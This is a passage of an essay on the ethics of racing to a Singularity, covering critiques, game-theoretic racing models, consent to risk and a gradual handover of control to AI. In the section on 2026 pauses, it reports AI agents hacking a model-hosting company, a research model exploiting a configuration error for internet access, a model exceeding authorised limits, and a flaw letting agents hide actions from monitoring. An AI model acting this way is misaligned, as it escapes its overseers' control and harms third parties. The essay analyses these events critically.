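The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make a more political criticism. They coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they regard as overlapping movements with roots in eugenics. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, has a page called *The TESCREAL Bundle* that presents their paper as an explanation of why companies want to build artificial general intelligence. The two argue that promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse both distract from the harm that AI already does,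 especially to marginalised people. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they also say that trying to create something like a "machine-god" has produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe". Engineers cannot test whether an unscoped system does its task safely, because the task is not clearly defined.

The term has many critics. The writer Ozy Brennan objects that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as one movement, and the philosopher Seth Lazar calls the label highly polemical. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on such systems do not hold these beliefs. Even a real link to eugenics would not show that a particular argument for a Singularity is wrong.

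Their complaint about present harm does not depend on anyone's motives. TIME reports that Gebru and her colleagues also study the technology industry's reliance on poorly paid and insecure workers, many of them in the Global South. If a company mistreats these workers, it wrongs them whether its managers want a Singularity or only a profit. The harm also happens during the process, so it still counts when we set aside everything that would follow a Singularity. In the second test, the laboratory that finished at one minute to noon would have its achievement, but it would also be responsible for whatever it did to people on the way. Visitors can likewise admire the pyramids without thinking that the pharaohs were right to conscript people to build them.

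## Accepting a Singularity as inevitable, and who may choose it

Someone who sees nothing good in a Singularity may still work towards one because they think nobody can prevent it. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A Singularity will come whatever anyone does.
2. There is no point in resisting something that will come whatever anyone does.
3. So people should welcome a Singularity, or try to be the ones who bring it about.

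Even if both premises are true, they give nobody a reason to welcome a Singularity. A family who learn that the river will flood tonight should carry the furniture upstairs, but they needn't be glad about the flood. Trying to build the first superintelligence makes more sense, but only if it matters who builds it. In that case, part of the outcome still depends on what people choose. If they can influence who builds it, they may also be able to influence when it is built and how carefully the builders work.

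The first premise is doubtful too. A Singularity, unlike an eclipse, would happen only if people built the machines. Anyone who calls it inevitable is predicting that enough people will choose to build them, and an engineer who says this is partly predicting their own behaviour. The engineer may reply that somebody else would take their job if they resigned. One engineer can often be replaced, but a company that employs many of the best researchers is harder to replace, and nobody would be left to replace all the developers if they stopped at once.

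### Predictions since 1904

*Making AI Inevitable* traces such predictions to the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams used the regular doubling of coal output to propose a "Law of Acceleration" for technology, which he later extended to thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Kurzweil accepts that growth in any one technology eventually levels off, in what forecasters call an S-curve. He argues that new technologies keep replacing old ones and that each has a steeper curve, so overall growth stays exponential. The forecaster Theodore Modis replies that the whole series may be the lower part of one large S-curve. It is hard to tell from the record so far who is right, because an S-curve and an exponential curve start out almost the same. When a quantity on a standard S-curve has reached 5 per cent of its ceiling, it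 is only 5 per cent below the exponential curve it seemed to follow. Modis has also been wrong about where growth would stop. He fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of people, but in the United States it has passed 90 per cent.

Bostrom claims only that superintelligence is likely, and relies partly on surveys of experts. *Making AI Inevitable* points out that 31 per cent of those asked answered the more recent survey, and that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the polls' creators. Many of them probably already took superintelligence seriously. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the idea that technology determines its own future. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, while people and organisations stay in control of it.

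Believing that a Singularity is inevitable can also help make it so. *Making AI Inevitable* argues that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Similarly, in a bank run, a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and each customer who rushes to withdraw their savings is acting reasonably, given what they expect the others to do.

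### The racing argument

Many people who want to get there first are thinking about a rival country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct their argument in *Against racing to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. Supporters of racing assume that people can build AGI soon, that a country with sole control of it could dominate the world, that every other country's security depends on which country that is, and that some rival is racing or will race.

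The table shows what each choice is worth to one country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the order of the numbers matters, not their exact size.

| The country's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, according to supporters | 4 | 2 |
| Race, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 1 |

On the supporters' figures, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to both countries racing, because hurrying makes several disasters more likely, including war and a machine that nobody controls. They also think racing makes safety research less useful. Much of that research aims to find out whether a system is dangerous, which is little help to a developer that can't stop without falling behind.

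They lower the value of racing alone because a lead might not bring dominance. A rival slightly behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. An intelligence explosion might produce a much bigger lead, but it would also make the winning country more likely to lose control of its machines.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but with their numbers it is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Their argument therefore relies on a further claim, that a country which races makes its rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival has a 40 per cent chance of racing if the country holds back and an 80 per cent chance if it races. Holding back is then worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and racing is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. But if the rival is already 70 per cent likely to race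 when the country holds back, holding back is worth 0.9 and racing is worth at least 1. A government that thinks its rival is almost certain to race may therefore race too, and so cause a race that might not otherwise have happened.

This calculation depends heavily on whether China is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no real race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI and researchers still moved freely between countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China still does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States has more to gain from restraint than supporters of racing think.

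Countries could also try to change what their rivals expect. One proposal is for each to threaten to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might give countries more time, but could also lead to missile attacks on data centres and even nuclear war. They prefer agreements that deter cheating and let each side check what the other is doing, though few people have worked out how to enforce such agreements.

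### Why fear may not be enough

One might expect the risk of catastrophe to stop a race by itself. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it might not. In a simplified version of the model, whichever of two laboratories deploys AGI first has a 90 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. The other laboratory gets no prize. If each is sure that the other will deploy anyway, then

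value of going first = 90 − 0.1*D*, and value of going second = −0.1*D*.

Going first is better than going second by 90, however large *D* is. If *D* is 2,000, the first laboratory can expect to lose 110 and the second 200. Both therefore hurry, although they would lose nothing if neither deployed. Tan calls such conditions the "suicide region".

Splitting the prize equally between the two laboratories would help, because neither would gain by going first. Tan also suggests making the laboratory that deploys pay for the damage, though nobody could collect the money if humanity went extinct.

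The model assumes that the race is already under way. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who studied the choice before a race begins and found that both sides can keep to safe development if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of going first. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that agreements are easier to reach early.

### What the 2026 pauses show

Tan predicts that smaller disasters won't slow developers down, but OpenAI did slow down after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Its new security standards caused significant costs and delays. In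 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. That month Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

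These events are good evidence against the claim that no developer can ever stop. Both companies accepted delays while competing for customers and investors. But the pauses were short. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the September pause lasted 11 days. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November.

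OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

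The pauses were also meant to make further progress possible. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Such pauses show that a company can stop, but not that it would give up further progress. Nobody has yet seen a leading company stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

### Handing over control

People could also lose control without any laboratory choosing that outcome. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, describes how in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on his site Hyperdimensional. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and run factories better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, competition will push them to stop interfering. Each decision to delegate may be sensible, but if every company delegates this way,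 people will no longer direct the economy. Ball says that many people in the industry quietly regard this as inevitable, and that he despises the idea.

He argues that people should stay in charge because they built civilisation, not because they are the most intelligent. He sees no reason why people should lose their standing to a machine, since a citizen doesn't lose theirs when a neighbour has better judgement. This is a good reason not to take power away from people, but a weaker reason to give machines none, because the neighbour also has a vote.

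The dispute became public in November 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees think people will and should safely hand over authority to AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on X, much of which appears in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He thinks self-determination matters more than efficiency, so people should reject rule by AI for the same reason they should reject autocracy. But he thinks letting AI do whole tasks, such as designing a cancer drug, is often desirable.

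The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* contrasts the post with his earlier remarks, including a 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around. He can consistently oppose an outcome he predicted. His distinction between tasks and government may not last, however. Ministers who relied on AI for their research, advice and administration might still sign every law without being able to judge any of them.

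Other executives have said much the same as Amodei. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for all control over their future. In a podcast quoted in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he described two ways AI could go badly wrong: people might cede control to machines and be unable to recover it, or one person, company or country might become far too powerful. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he thinks companies can prevent a gradual handover only if they take competitive pressure into account.

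None of these leaders defended a handover, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that any of them has a plan to avoid one. He thinks the only good alternative is not to build superintelligent AI. He also quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says a handover is easy to oppose in principle, but that organisations keep giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals. An executive who promises both superhuman machines and lasting human control needs to explain how people would control changes they could no longer understand.

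### May a few people take the risk for everyone?

If a laboratory has good reason to think a Singularity would bring enormous benefits on average, someone who cares only about the total benefit will say that it may go ahead. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), argues instead that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. In his example, a technician is trapped in a television station and in severe pain, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose nearly as much as the technician is suffering.

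The two views often agree about risks. A vaccine that saves thousands of lives and kills one person in a million improves everyone's prospects, so each person has a reason to accept it before anyone knows who will die from it. On the figures behind Bostrom's break-even risk, each person could also have a reason to accept a launch, since almost everyone alive would gain life expectancy.

They disagree when some people's prospects get worse. Suppose a launch has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Even allowing for that risk, nine people in ten would each gain 100 expected years. The tenth would get no treatment, and so would lose an expected 4 of their 40 remaining years. The average gain is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 4 = 89.6 years, which is more than enough to justify the launch for someone who counts only the total. But the people left out would be risking their lives for other people's benefit,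 and could reasonably refuse. The laboratory might answer them by guaranteeing everyone treatment, but it would find it harder to answer someone who doesn't want a very long life and cares most about whether their grandchildren will have a future.

Even a person who would benefit may have a right to refuse. Bostrom compares a launch to a dangerous operation, but a surgeon who is sure an operation is in a patient's interest still has to ask the patient. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*, Amodei agrees that AI development is "an experiment", and medical researchers also need their subjects' consent.

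Giving everyone a veto over a Singularity would be impractical. Aeroplanes occasionally crash into houses, and nobody asks each householder before a flight. But that risk is tiny, most householders benefit from air travel, and they can vote for governments that regulate it. The risk from a superintelligence may be far greater. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people are making the decisions. tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju* reports that when the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei answered that nobody had. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* describes his November 2026 post, which argued that no single decision-maker should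 settle how much AI does by itself.

A supporter of a launch might object that waiting also puts people at risk, because some will die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured. Those deaths would be a serious loss, but most people think failing to save someone is different from endangering someone else to save them. For example, a patient who will die without a new kidney may not take one from an unwilling stranger.

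People also need to know roughly what they are agreeing to. A patient can consent to surgery without understanding every incision, but not without some idea of the odds and likely results. If nobody can estimate these for a Singularity, people could only accept a gamble with unknown odds. They also couldn't change their minds afterwards. In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of his New York Times column, Ezra Klein asks whether Americans would press a button that made them richer than ever but gave China permanent supremacy. He thinks AI optimists are offering a more extreme version of this bargain, with machines in China's place.

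In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in the United States. Sixty-four per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. These results are some evidence of what Americans think about superintelligence, but the institute has a strong position on the subject, and few people would object to waiting for proof of safety if the question doesn't mention what they might lose by waiting.

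In October 2025 the institute also published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Public support would matter even if scientists reached that consensus, because people may refuse even a safe superintelligence. Strong buy-in does not require everyone's agreement, however, and the statement does not specify which public has to agree. A large majority of Americans could authorise their government to take the risk, but they could not consent for people in Nigeria or Indonesia, who would face the same danger.
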